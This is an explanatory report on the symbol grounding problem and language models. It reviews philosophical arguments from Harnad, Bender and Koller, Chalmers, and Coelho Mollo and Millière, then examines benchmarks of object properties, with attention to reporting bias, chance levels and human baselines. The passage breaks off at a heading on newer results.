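# Symbol grounding in large language models: the evidence from physical commonsense, spatial and conceptual tasks

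## What is the symbol grounding problem, and how does it apply to language models?

The symbol grounding problem is how to explain the way symbols, such as words, become connected to the things they stand for. It arose in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, and became a practical question when developers began to build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn mostly from written text. A model trained only on text can write pages about lemons without any contact with a lemon, and researchers disagree about whether its word "lemon" has any connection to the fruit. Many of them have tried to make progress by testing models with questions about weight, use, position or duration, which people seem to answer from their experience of the physical world.

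### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The standard formulation comes from the psychologist Stevan Harnad's 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, which criticized the theory that the mind is a symbol system. A symbol system combines tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. An observer can interpret the tokens as words or chess pieces, but that interpretation comes from the observer and is not part of the system. The philosopher John Searle had made a related point in 1980. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, following rules for turning Chinese questions into Chinese answers. He would appear to speak Chinese without understanding any of it.

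Harnad illustrated the problem with a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Suppose it were your only source for learning the language. Each string of characters you looked up would lead only to more strings to look up. Harnad thought learning Chinese this way would be difficult but conceivable for an adult who already spoke another language, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar using a first language and knowledge of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and he believed a purely symbolic machine was in the same position.

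*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the circularity of definitions with a toy dictionary of fifteen words. "Good" means "not bad" and "bad" means "not good"; an apple is a red fruit, a fruit is an eatable thing, and "eatable" means "good". A reader who knows none of the words cannot learn any of them from the definitions. A reader who already knows "bad", "light", "not" and "thing" can work out "good" and "dark", then "eatable", then "fruit", but cannot learn "color", which is defined as "dark or light", without knowing "or". With "or" as a fifth known word, the reader can learn all the rest. No set of four words is enough, because the dictionary contains five separate circles of definition and the reader must already know at least one word in each.

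In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues (2014) analysed four dictionaries, the largest with about 248,000 words, and found that roughly 1% of a dictionary's words can define all the rest. The calculation makes defining words easier by ignoring grammar and keeping only the most common meaning of each word. Still, the result suggests that a learner would need direct experience for only a small vocabulary and could in principle learn the rest from definitions.

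Harnad's account of how that small vocabulary is grounded starts from what people can do with their senses. A horse casts many shapes on the retina, and internal copies of those shapes ("iconic representations") let a person tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. The copies are not enough to identify an animal as a horse, because there are too many of them and they blend into the shapes of mules and donkeys. So the learner must also find, by trial and correction, the features that reliably separate horses from everything easily mistaken for one. Harnad called the result a "categorical representation", and the name "horse" attaches to it. He suggested that neural networks might learn such features. Once some names are grounded this way, people can learn others from descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could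 identify a zebra the first time they saw one.

### What next-token training provides

At first sight, a language model's training looks much like the dictionary case. Software splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text is "She dropped the glass and it shattered", and the model gave "shattered" a probability of 0.20. The penalty is −ln 0.20, about 1.61. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it would give "shattered" a slightly higher probability next time; at 0.25 the penalty would be 1.39. Jurafsky and Martin (2026),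 in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, call this stage pretraining and attribute the models' knowledge of language and the world to this process, repeated over a very large body of text. Chatbots then go through further training that rewards helpful and accurate answers.

A language model's training penalty depends only on which tokens follow which, so the model learns relations among words. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (Friedrich, Fischer and Raab, 2025) gives the example of "red". For a language model, its meaning comes only from the words it appears with, such as "apple", "sunrise", "wine" and "communist", whereas a person has also seen the colour. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) argues that definitions can convey meaning only to someone who already has some grounded words. On this view, a model like GPT-4 has none, so it lacks even the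 indirect grounding that a human reader gets from an encyclopedia. It can still explain a new word to a person, as a dictionary can, because the person already has grounded words.

The comparison with a dictionary has limits, though, because training data contains definitions along with recipes, accident reports, furniture catalogues with weights in kilograms, and people's descriptions of what they saw that morning. Philosophers still disagree about whether this material gives a model an indirect link to the world or is only a larger dictionary.

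### What "grounded" can mean

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "grounding" in different senses. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) count five in the literature, including a conversational one (two speakers confirming that they understand each other) that has little to do with Harnad's problem. Three senses matter for the tests.

One aspect of grounding is reference, the relation between a symbol and what it is about. The word "Paris" is about the city of Paris, and so is a map of it. A person can refer to something without having encountered it first-hand. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, gives the example of her paternal grandmother's name. Her readers have never met her grandmother, but they can talk about her because they learned her name from someone who has.

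Sensorimotor grounding is a claim about how the senses and bodily movement contribute to concepts in the mind. Researchers on grounded cognition hold that understanding "kick" partly re-activates the states involved in kicking. In one well-known type of experiment, people read that someone hammered a nail into either the wall or the floor, and then see a picture of a nail. They tend to confirm faster that the sentence mentioned a nail when the picture shows it horizontal after "wall" and vertical after "floor", although neither sentence gives the nail's direction. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, reads this as good evidence that some mental simulation happens and much weaker evidence that understanding requires it, since the simulation could be a by-product. Stimulating the hand or leg area of the motor cortex does change how fast people recognise arm words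 and leg words, which suggests that simulation contributes to understanding, but Trott calls evidence of this kind spottier. If simulation is only a by-product, a language model without senses would lack nothing essential to understanding.

The remaining sense of grounding is the correct use of symbols in the world. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, calls a symbol grounded when there is a method for deciding which objects it fits, such as a pattern recogniser that works on camera data. A system whose "red" is grounded in this way hands over the red ball when asked for it. The robot Shakey was already using grounded symbols by that standard in the early 1970s, when it could obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid. Steels was not satisfied with Shakey, because its programmers had worked out by hand what "big" and "pyramid"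 should pick out, and he thought a robot should set up those links itself.

A person or machine can be grounded in one sense but not another. A person blind from birth can refer to red without having seen it, and the robot Shakey could find a pyramid without perceiving it in anything like the way a human does. So a finding about a model's grounding means little until one knows which sense it concerns.

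### Why the same tasks keep appearing

Reference and sensorimotor grounding are hard to observe directly in a system whose input and output are text, so researchers have looked for questions that people seem to answer by drawing on perception and action. This report calls these grounding-dependent tasks. They reason that a model with only relations among words should do well on questions about capital cities and badly on these tasks.

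Physical properties are an obvious example of what people learn from experience but rarely write down. Most people know that a brick is heavier than a bath sponge, but few texts mention it. Reporting bias is the tendency of texts to leave out what everybody knows and mention what is unusual. For example, black sheep are mentioned out of proportion to their numbers. An object's physical properties also make certain actions possible, and these possibilities are called affordances. Many of them appear in no manual, such as using an upturned bucket as a stool. Questions about space (what is behind you after you turn round) and time (whether the kettle will boil before the toast is done) also draw on experience of moving through rooms and waiting for things.

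These questions are also practical because they fit into a sentence or two and usually have an answer that people agree on. But a right answer does not show how the model got it. Pavlick notes that such question sets only purport to require reasoning about the physical world, and she distinguishes performance from underlying competence. A model may produce "brick" by recalling an association stored in training, without working anything out.

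### How to read the scores

The chance level, which is the average score expected from guessing, is 50% for questions with two options, like the one about the brick and the sponge, and 25% for questions with four. On a short test, luck can move a score well away from the chance level. A model that guesses on 100 two-option questions will get between 40 and 60 right about 95% of the time, so a score of 57 is only weak evidence that a model is doing better than guessing.

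People do not score 100% either, because some questions are badly worded and others have no clear answer (is a cat heavier than a cushion?). The human baseline is the score people get on the same items. If it is 88%, a model that scores 86% is about level with people, and describing it as 14 points short of perfect would be misleading.

Other tests ask for ratings, such as how strongly people experience something by smell, from 0 to 5. Psychologists publish tables of people's average ratings, known as norms, and researchers compare a model's ratings with these norms using correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of values rise and fall together. If people give garlic 4.5, soap 3.5, paper 1.5 and glass 0.5, and a model gives them 5, 4, 2 and 1, the correlation is 1. Every one of the model's ratings is half a point too high, but adding the same amount to every rating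 doesn't change the correlation.

People also disagree with one another, which limits how closely a model can match their ratings. To estimate this limit, researchers can split the human raters into two groups and correlate the groups' averages. If the correlation is 0.85, that is the human ceiling. A model at 0.83 then has almost no room to improve, while a model at 0.60 is 0.25 below the ceiling.

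There are two common ways to get an answer out of a model in the first place. Prompting puts the question in words and reads the reply. The alternative skips the question and compares log-probabilities. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum, over its tokens, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it:

log P(sentence) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

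If a model assigns "The brick is heavier than the sponge" a natural-log probability of −21 and the reversed sentence −24, it treats the true sentence as about twenty times as probable (e³ ≈ 20). Comparing probabilities this way was the dominant method for sentence pairs until 2023, according to *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024), a test of basic world knowledge. But the probabilities also depend on how common the words are and how many other ways there are to say the same thing, so "The anvil is heavy" may score below "The pillow is heavy" because people seldom write about anvils. Prompting avoids that problem, but a model can mishandle the instructions or the answer format. *EWoK* reports results from both methods.

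Minimal pairs guard against a different kind of false success. A minimal pair is two items that differ in one small change, which reverses the right answer. EWoK uses a pair of contexts and a pair of target sentences. For example, an item might pair the contexts "Ana pushed the cup off the table" and "Ana pushed the cup across the table" with the targets "The cup fell to the floor" and "The cup stayed on the table". Each target fits only one context, so a model that simply favours sentences about falling cups does no better than chance. Comparing the same target across both contexts also removes most of the word-frequency problem, because the scored words are identical. If an item counts only when both targets come out right, independent guesses succeed 25% of the time instead of 50%.

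### Which models learned from text alone

A text-only model is trained only on text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and many of the small open models whose internal workings researchers study. A multimodal model is also trained on images, sound or video. The GPT, Claude and Gemini families have all accepted images since 2023 or early 2024, so the commercial models in most studies from 2026, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are multimodal even when the test contains only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a further type, robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language and the robot's own movements.

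This limits what any single result can show. When GPT-5.4 ranks objects correctly by weight, nobody can attribute the success to text alone, because images may have contributed and the company does not publish enough about the training data to tell. A text-only model's failure is just as hard to interpret, since it may come from the model's size or age rather than the lack of images. Separating these causes requires comparing models that differ only in their training data, and very few commercial systems allow this.

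## Can success on a task show that a model's words are grounded?

A high score on questions about bricks and sponges would settle the matter if only a model with grounded words could get one. Linguists and philosophers disagree about whether that is so, and much of the disagreement goes back to an argument against text-only models that the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) made in *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU stands for natural language understanding). It has three steps:

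1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside language.
2. A model that learns only by predicting text sees the words and nothing of what they relate to.
3. So the model cannot learn meaning, however much text it reads.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Their working definition of meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, which pairs each expression in the set E with the communicative intents in the set I that a speaker may use it to convey. Understanding an expression e means recovering the intent i behind it. For example, someone who says "there's a draught in here" may want the window shut, but a transcript of the conversation contains only the sentence, not the window.

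Bender and Koller's thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting over an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk, because any coherent reply will do. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so it sends the sort of praise B used to send, and A may well accept it. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for a way to defend herself. The octopus can't give useful advice, and Bender and Koller argue that the deception would fail at this point.

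When they typed A's plea into GPT-2, a text-only model that OpenAI released in 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times and got seven, six, ten, five and a passage that never gave a sum. They wrongly argued that no pure language model could do such sums, which later text-only models do easily. The catapult example is also less convincing now, since current models often give plausible replies to questions like that one, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out in a footnote.

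Bender and Koller argued that more text would not help, because people always have new things to talk about and the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. But a model can predict text without memorising it. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model needs less capacity to keep track of the situation than to store sentences. Training should therefore favour keeping track, at least where the text is regular enough.

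Another of Bender and Koller's examples is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub and then asked to run a program. Colleagues objected that this code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with correct outputs. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could learn some of Java's meaning from the tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. This looks like a large concession, because ordinary writing is full of similar material, such as catalogues that list weights.

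### Does meaning need the senses?

Pavlick questions the premise that meaning is a relation to something outside language. She separates two requirements that critics tend to treat as one, communicative intent and contact with the world. Somebody who invents a private notation to work out a problem means something by its symbols without intending to communicate. Conceptual role semantics, an established theory, holds that a symbol gets most or all of its meaning from its role in thought and inference. "The first baby born on 1st July 2037" means something although nobody can point to the baby. Pavlick also cites research in which no change to a raccoon's observable properties seemed to alter children's beliefs about what makes it a raccoon. She doesn't claim that the theory is right, only that informed people disagree about it. A lack of grounding therefore doesn't settle in advance whether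 the words of text-only models have meaning, and the question is partly empirical. Pavlick considers evidence from a model's internal workings, which a later section covers, more useful than its scores.

A related argument holds that language models cannot think because thinking requires senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, rejects this premise. He asks us to imagine a being that has never sensed anything and at first thinks only about arithmetic, beginning with simple sums and later proving that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, so Chalmers looks for a reason it might be impossible. The obvious candidate is the theory that all concepts are partly made of sensory experience. He thinks the evidence supports this for some concepts, such as "red", but not for "two".

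Chalmers then gives the being language through a channel that involves no sight, hearing or touch. After reading that Obama was US president from 2009 and comes from Hawaii, it could begin to think about Obama, much as a newspaper reader does. It would still have only a partial grasp of "red", like Mary, who in a well-known thought experiment learns all about colour inside a black-and-white room. Its grasp of concepts of bodily action such as walking would also be partial, as arguably would its grasp of concepts of space. Chalmers leaves open whether language models think, but concludes that a lack of senses isn't enough to show that they don't.

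If senses are not essential to most thinking, adding images to a model's training should not help much with tasks set entirely in words. Chalmers cites OpenAI's tests of text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4 on law school exams and similar tests. The scores were equal or very close, and he suggests that the multimodal version's small advantages came from facts that the images contained and the text lacked. However, law exams are a poor test of whether senses matter. Questions about which of two bags is heavier would bear more directly on grounding.

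### Reference through a causal history

Coelho Mollo and Millière go further than Chalmers and argue that some existing models' words do refer to things. They borrow two conditions from philosophical theories of how brain states come to be about anything. First, a state must carry information about a thing, as smoke carries information about fire. That isn't enough, because every effect carries information about its cause. Second, the state must have the function of carrying that information, which it gets through selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts that pumped blood kept their owners alive. Having a function also makes error possible. Some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so when they respond to an edge that exists only in an optical illusion, their response is an error.

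Text-only models meet the information condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. Similarly, most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any, but their word still refers to it. The two philosophers argue that models meet the selection condition mainly through the training that follows next-token prediction. Human judges compare pairs of answers and prefer, for example, the more accurate one, and the training procedure makes answers like it more probable. This training preserves internal states that help produce accurate answers, and it does so because those states carry information about how things are. A state can have the function of carrying this information and sometimes fail to do so, so the model may still make mistakes. More tentatively, they argue that next-token prediction can be enough by itself in restricted settings such as board games.

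On this account, reference depends on whether training selected internal states for tracking the world, and a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod found it odd that a relatively marginal procedure like fine-tuning should determine whether a model has meaning, when it isn't what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is a separate matter, and that many simple organisms have meaningful internal states.

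Wojciech Kryszak raised a deeper objection in a comment on the blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*. He asked how a language model differs from a controller that keeps an oven at a set temperature, since engineers also tune the controller's internal states so that it behaves successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could perhaps accept that such a controller represents temperature. They say explicitly that they are not claiming that models understand anything, so "grounded" in their sense does not imply understanding.

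Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that referential grounding is only one more concept about grounding, stated in words and connected to other words, so it cannot be grounding itself. Put like that, the objection seems to count against theories of anything, since a theory of digestion is also made of words and stomachs still digest food.

### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, start from much the same facts and reach the opposite verdict. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the mappings between them, to compare two routes from a question to claims about the world. Let h be a person's situation, meaning what they know and what they want to find out. P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable human writing, and P_AI(h)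 is the set of claims that a user reads off the model's answer. The model's answer is sound when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

and any claim outside the human set is a hallucination. Suppose someone asks whether bowling balls float, and reliable sources support the claim that light ones float and heavy ones sink. A model that answers "light ones float" is sound, though incomplete. "They all sink" is a hallucination.

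In their diagram, humans also have a direct arrow from their situation to the world, which stands for experience, such as dropping the ball into a lake. The model has no such arrow. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models get round the symbol grounding problem, without solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. They also regard hallucinations as a consequence of this arrangement that better engineering would not remove.

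So both camps agree that a model's link to the world comes through human authors, but they disagree about whether that link can ground the model's own words. In the uranium example, a person who has only read about uranium still knows other words, such as "metal" and "heavy", from experience. Harnad, who recently restated his position in *Language Writ Large*, holds that a language model has no such words to build on. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in the blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, acknowledge that a model's complete dependence on other people's contact with the world makes it substantially different from the biological case, but they don't think this prevents reference.

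### What each view predicts

| View | Do a text-only model's words refer? | What to expect on text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | No | Good imitation in routine exchanges, failure on a sufficiently sensitive test |
| Harnad | No | Useful explanations, as from a dictionary |
| Floridi and colleagues | Only through people | Right answers where human writing covers the question, with some hallucination |
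| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes, in some areas | Nothing in particular, because quality and reference are separate |
| Chalmers | They can, if the model can think | Similar scores with and without images, and a partial grasp of words like "red" |
| Pavlick | Open | Either result, because scores reveal little about competence |

A correct answer doesn't settle whether a model's words are grounded, because each side can explain it. If a text-only model correctly answers that a brick sinks deeper into fresh snow than a bath sponge of the same size, Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that training selected an internal state that tracks weight. Floridi and colleagues can say that the model drew on text by people who have handled bricks, and Harnad can say that a dictionary can also be right about bricks. Bender and Koller can say that the question was not sensitive enough to detect a lack of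 meaning. A wrong answer doesn't settle the matter either, since the model could have a grounded state that misrepresents weight, or it could be ungrounded and lack the relevant text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the problem with a thought experiment called "Swamp LLM", in which a developer sets an untrained model's parameters at random and, by coincidence, they match those of a fully trained model. The two models would behave alike and get the same score on any test. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account implies that only the trained model's words refer, because the other model has no history. If they are right about what reference is, no test of outputs could detect it. The account given by Floridi and colleagues has a similar consequence, because a model could give sound answers to every question and still have no arrow from experience.

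Bender and Koller tied part of their case to test results, and the results on arithmetic went against them. Their argument survives because they never specified how sensitive a sufficient test must be. It also applies only to systems trained purely on text prediction. They accepted that a model can learn some aspects of meaning from data that contains more than form, such as human labels or photographs paired with text. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are multimodal and were trained with human feedback, so their success on a task is no evidence against the argument.

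*The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* (Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty, 2024) compares studying a chatbot's output to learn about human language with studying a Cessna to learn how birds fly. Both fly, but the plane's flight doesn't show how a bird flaps its wings, so similar behaviour isn't enough to infer a shared mechanism.

Scores can still answer the narrower question of whether a model has and can use the information about weight, position or duration that people are thought to get from experience. If a text-only model does well on many careful tests, then text contains more of that information than the dictionary comparison suggests. If it keeps failing on one kind of question, that is a reason to look for something text leaves out. Both conclusions depend on the tests measuring what they are meant to measure.

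### How a score can mislead

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested 13 model versions directly on both problems, including ChatGPT o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several small open models. The frame problem is how a machine can tell which facts matter to a task. To test it, Oka had each model act as a city guide, choosing a route to the library and judging whether details such as a building close to collapse or mimosa in bloom mattered. For symbol grounding, Oka invented an object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. The models had to imagine a story with a kluben in it, describe the traits it would show if it had emotions, and explain how its warmth relates to its absorbing light. Each model answered five times, and ChatGPT-4o graded every answer on six criteria, for a maximum of 60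 points.

| Model | Frame problem (out of 60) | Symbol grounding (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 54.2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 50.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (base) | 5.4 | 10.4 |

These results show only that the commercial models of early 2025 could build on an unfamiliar description in a way that ChatGPT-4o rated as coherent across repeated runs, and that very small models mostly couldn't. They can't settle whether "kluben" is grounded for any model, because there are no klubens for the word to refer to. The questions also don't test whether a model knows what "soft" and "elastic" imply. Asking what happens to a kluben under a heavy book would have come closer to testing that.

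The usual worry with benchmarks is that a model may recall a question or its answer from training, so researchers write improbable questions. Pavlick mentions one about getting a sofa onto the roof of a house without a pulley, a ladder or a crane. Asking about an invented object also helps prevent recall, but only partly. Writers have linked warmth with kindness for centuries, so a model can describe a warm object's emotions from stock metaphors.

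Surface cues are features of a question or answer that let a model score points without the ability the test is meant to measure. Bender and Koller describe two cases from 2019 involving BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of everyday arguments until Niven and Kao added altered copies of the questions, so that the words that had hinted at the right answer were equally common under both answers. Its score then fell to chance. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT tended to judge that one sentence followed from another when the two shared most of their words, as with "The dog was chased by the cat" and "The dog chased the cat". It scored well below chance on items designed so that this habit gave the wrong answer. Paired scoring, which a later section describes, is one defence. Oka's test also has a surface cue. Two of its six criteria are originality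 and style, and a model can earn those 20 points by writing well about anything.

A model's score can depend as much on the answer format as on the question. The table includes two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a base model and an Instruct model that has had further training in following instructions. The Instruct model scored about 40 points higher on the kluben questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that instruction tuning might give a model's states functions that involve the world, so on their account the Instruct model could be better grounded. A simpler explanation is that a base model often continues the text instead of answering the question. The smaller Llama 3.2 1B Instruct scored 6, 49, 0, 45 and 6 on its five attempts, and Oka attributes some of the low scores to missing responses. The script in Oka's appendix also sends the open models plain text, without the formatting that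 marks a user's message in an instruct model's training, so their scores may be too low.

The benchmark has no human baseline, and no person graded the answers. If people averaged 35 on the kluben questions, o3's 56.6 would mostly reflect the grader's bias toward polished prose. The grader, ChatGPT-4o, also marked its own answers. Oka numbered the responses to hide which model wrote them, but their style was still visible. Oka lists the reliance on a single AI grader as a limitation and recommends human subjects and expert human graders for future work.

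Even with a good human baseline, a gap between a text-only model and people could have causes other than missing grounding. A cleaner comparison would use two models trained on identical language, only one of which has access to the world, but Pavlick points out that nobody knows the right way to give a model that access. Her group tried it with language from cooking videos and found no measurable difference. She doesn't treat this result as support for her case, because the grounded model may have been badly trained.

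## Do language models know the colours, sizes, weights and textures of objects?

Some of the simplest grounding-dependent tasks test knowledge of everyday objects' properties. In attribute classification, a model gets the name of an object and must either state one of its properties (is a sponge soft?) or compare it with another object (is a toaster heavier than a wooden spoon?). Texts seldom state the answers, so early researchers expected text-only models to do badly, and at first they did.

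### How text misleads a model about bananas

Writers tend to mention an object's colour when it is unusual, so text misrepresents how common each colour is. This is called reporting bias. Suppose the shops in a town hold 1,000 bananas, of which 800 are yellow, 150 green and 50 brown. Writers usually call a yellow banana just a "banana", so they mention the colour of only 20 yellow ones, compared with 60 green ones and 20 brown ones. Green bananas are then 15% of the fruit but 60% of the bananas whose colour appears in print.

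Training rewards a model for matching the print. If the next word is one of the three colours, a model that gives green, yellow and brown the probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 pays an average penalty of

−(0.60 ln 0.60 + 0.20 ln 0.20 + 0.20 ln 0.20) ≈ 0.95

A model that gives the true shares of the fruit, 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, pays

−(0.60 ln 0.15 + 0.20 ln 0.80 + 0.20 ln 0.05) ≈ 1.78

So training pushes the model towards "green", and it will give that answer when asked what colour bananas are. A model can avoid the error only if it learns that different colours tend to follow "Most bananas are" and "She picked up a".

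The distortion in real text is large. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" appears about 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. They also found that a colour word comes directly before the object's name in 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, compared with 20.3% for objects that come in any colour, such as cars.

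### Early tests of colour, size and weight

To see whether models inherit this bias, Paik and colleagues built a dataset called CoDa. Crowd workers rated how often each of 521 objects appears in each of eleven colours, and the researchers compared these ratings with the probabilities that models gave to sentences like "Most bananas are yellow". On the 198 objects with one typical colour, the best version of RoBERTa, a text-only model from 2019, ranked the right colour first 42.9% of the time, and the best version of GPT-2 did so 40.4% of the time. Guessing would give about 9%, but picking the colour that most often precedes the object's name in Google Books gives 43.9%. The models therefore did no better than word counts, even though their scores used each model's best result for each object across several wordings.

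Larger models did much better a year later. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, both text-only, on the same objects. Given five worked examples, the largest GPT-3 got 82.3% of the one-colour objects right and the largest PaLM 80.8%. Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's errors and judged only one (red picnic baskets) to be a clear mistake. They blamed the other nine on ambiguous questions or the way the dataset was built. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, its answers moved closer to people's ratings and slightly further from the word counts.

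It is less clear why large models are not limited by the biased counts. Liu and colleagues point out that the counts cover only colour words next to an object's name, while a large model may remember a longer passage that gives the usual colour. It may also have learned what "most" implies. Neither explanation requires the model to have seen the object, but the result is evidence against the earlier prediction that text-only models would reproduce the biases in the counts.

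Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?*, tested eight properties with two-option questions. OPT-175B, a text-only model about the size of GPT-3, was most accurate on material (85%) and colour (83%), followed by shape (66%), temperature (60%), size (59%), hardness (57%) and height (56%). On weight it scored 50%, which is chance, although the two objects in each pair differed by more than a pound.

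The low scores may partly reflect the format of the questions. For colour, shape and material, the model chose between two values for one object, such as green or black for a melon, and word associations help with that choice. For the other properties, it compared two objects. Li and colleagues gave it pairs of sentences such as "A coin is smaller than a table" and "A coin is larger than a table", and treated the one with the higher probability as its answer. A model that always assigns a higher probability to the more common comparative will be right about half the time, whatever information it has about coins. This would explain why LLaMA-1 7B, another text-only model, scored 50.00% on height under every wording. A score at chance on this test is weak evidence that the model lacked the information.

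### Stating, comparing and using a property

For the NEWTON benchmark, presented in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Physical Reasoning?*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) collected people's ratings of everyday objects on eight attributes: malleability, elasticity, stiffness, softness, sharpness, surface smoothness, surface hardness and brittleness. They generated 160,000 questions from 2,800 object-attribute pairs. NEWTON does not test weight or size, though later work sometimes describes it as doing so.

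GPT-4 was the best model overall on each kind of question. The last column below shows its score corrected for guessing, calculated as (score − chance) ÷ (100 − chance).

| Task | Example | Chance | GPT-4 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the attribute | Is an object's brittleness low, moderate or high? | 33% | 57.1% | 36% |
| Judge a statement | True or false: a grater is sharper than clothing | 50% | 69.6% | 39% |
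| Pick from four | Which is sharpest: antacid, thumbtack, dress suit or baseball glove? | 25% | 78.7% | 72% |
| Use it in a scenario | Which of four objects should go at the bottom of a backpack? | 25% | 87.7% | 84% |

GPT-4 did worst on the most direct question, which asks it to state an object's attribute. Answering requires a cut-off as well as knowledge of the object, because the model has to put the line between "moderate" and "high" where the annotators put it. Someone who knows how a raincoat behaves could still disagree with them about whether it is "somewhat" malleable. To pick an object from a list, the model only has to know how the objects rank. The scenario questions are easier still, because each offers one suitable object and three from the opposite end of the scale. One packing question that Wang and colleagues generated offers a banner, an ax, a smoothie and an oil lamp.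 People also write a lot about how to pack bags, so a model may just be recalling that advice.

Scenario scores have problems too. GPT-4 scored lowest, at 50.8%, on a scenario in which a robot sorts objects by tossing them into bins and the model must choose which object to remove. The published template marks an object with low brittleness and high elasticity as the right answer, although that object is the most likely to survive being thrown. If the answer key follows the template, GPT-4 lost marks for sensible answers. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses NEWTON scenarios in a better form, as minimal pairs that swap "top" for "bottom" or "keep" for "remove".

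GPT-4's score on the four-option questions also varied from 66.4% to 79.2% across three phrasings. Adding eight worked examples raised its true/false score from 71.6% to 80.8% but lowered its four-option score from 79.2% to 58.2%.

### How far people agree with each other

In their main comparison on single attributes, Wang and colleagues put GPT-4 at 50% and people at 84%. The human figure is how often the annotators agreed with their own majority (84.4%), and no separate group of people answered the questions. Wang and colleagues multiplied each model's accuracy by this agreement rate, which lowered GPT-4's score from 57.1% to 49.7%. A model that always matched the majority would score 84.4%, so GPT-4 was well below the maximum, but by less than readers would think if they took 50% as its accuracy.

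The ceiling depends on which questions were kept. Wang and colleagues kept an object-attribute pair only if at least three quarters of its annotators agreed on an answer at one end of the three-point scale. More than 700 objects and eight attributes make over 5,600 possible pairs, of which 2,800 remained. For about half the pairs, people either disagreed or chose the middle. Because those pairs were removed, NEWTON can't test whether a model knows that some things are moderately stiff.

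Dropping the middle ratings also meant that "moderate" was never correct, but the questions still offered it as an option and the models tended to choose it. This may be why GPT-4 matched people on only 10.3% of objects for stiffness, far below chance.

The remaining answers were also lopsided. On brittleness, five models matched people on exactly 7.5% of objects, almost certainly because each gave the same answer for every object. GPT-4 matched people on exactly 92.5%, the score for always giving the opposite answer. Brittleness was GPT-4's best attribute, but that score may reflect only the fact that most household objects don't shatter easily.

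Disagreement is just as common when people can see the objects. *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties* (Kolari, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2025) used 1,080 questions about pictures, such as how many of the objects are made of wood. A second annotator's answers matched the original ones on 756 questions, or 70%. One cause of disagreement was objects that only partly fit, like a knife with a metal blade and a wooden handle. A third annotator then reworded or replaced the disputed questions. Without this kind of revision, a model that scored 70% could be as good as a person.

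### Newer results

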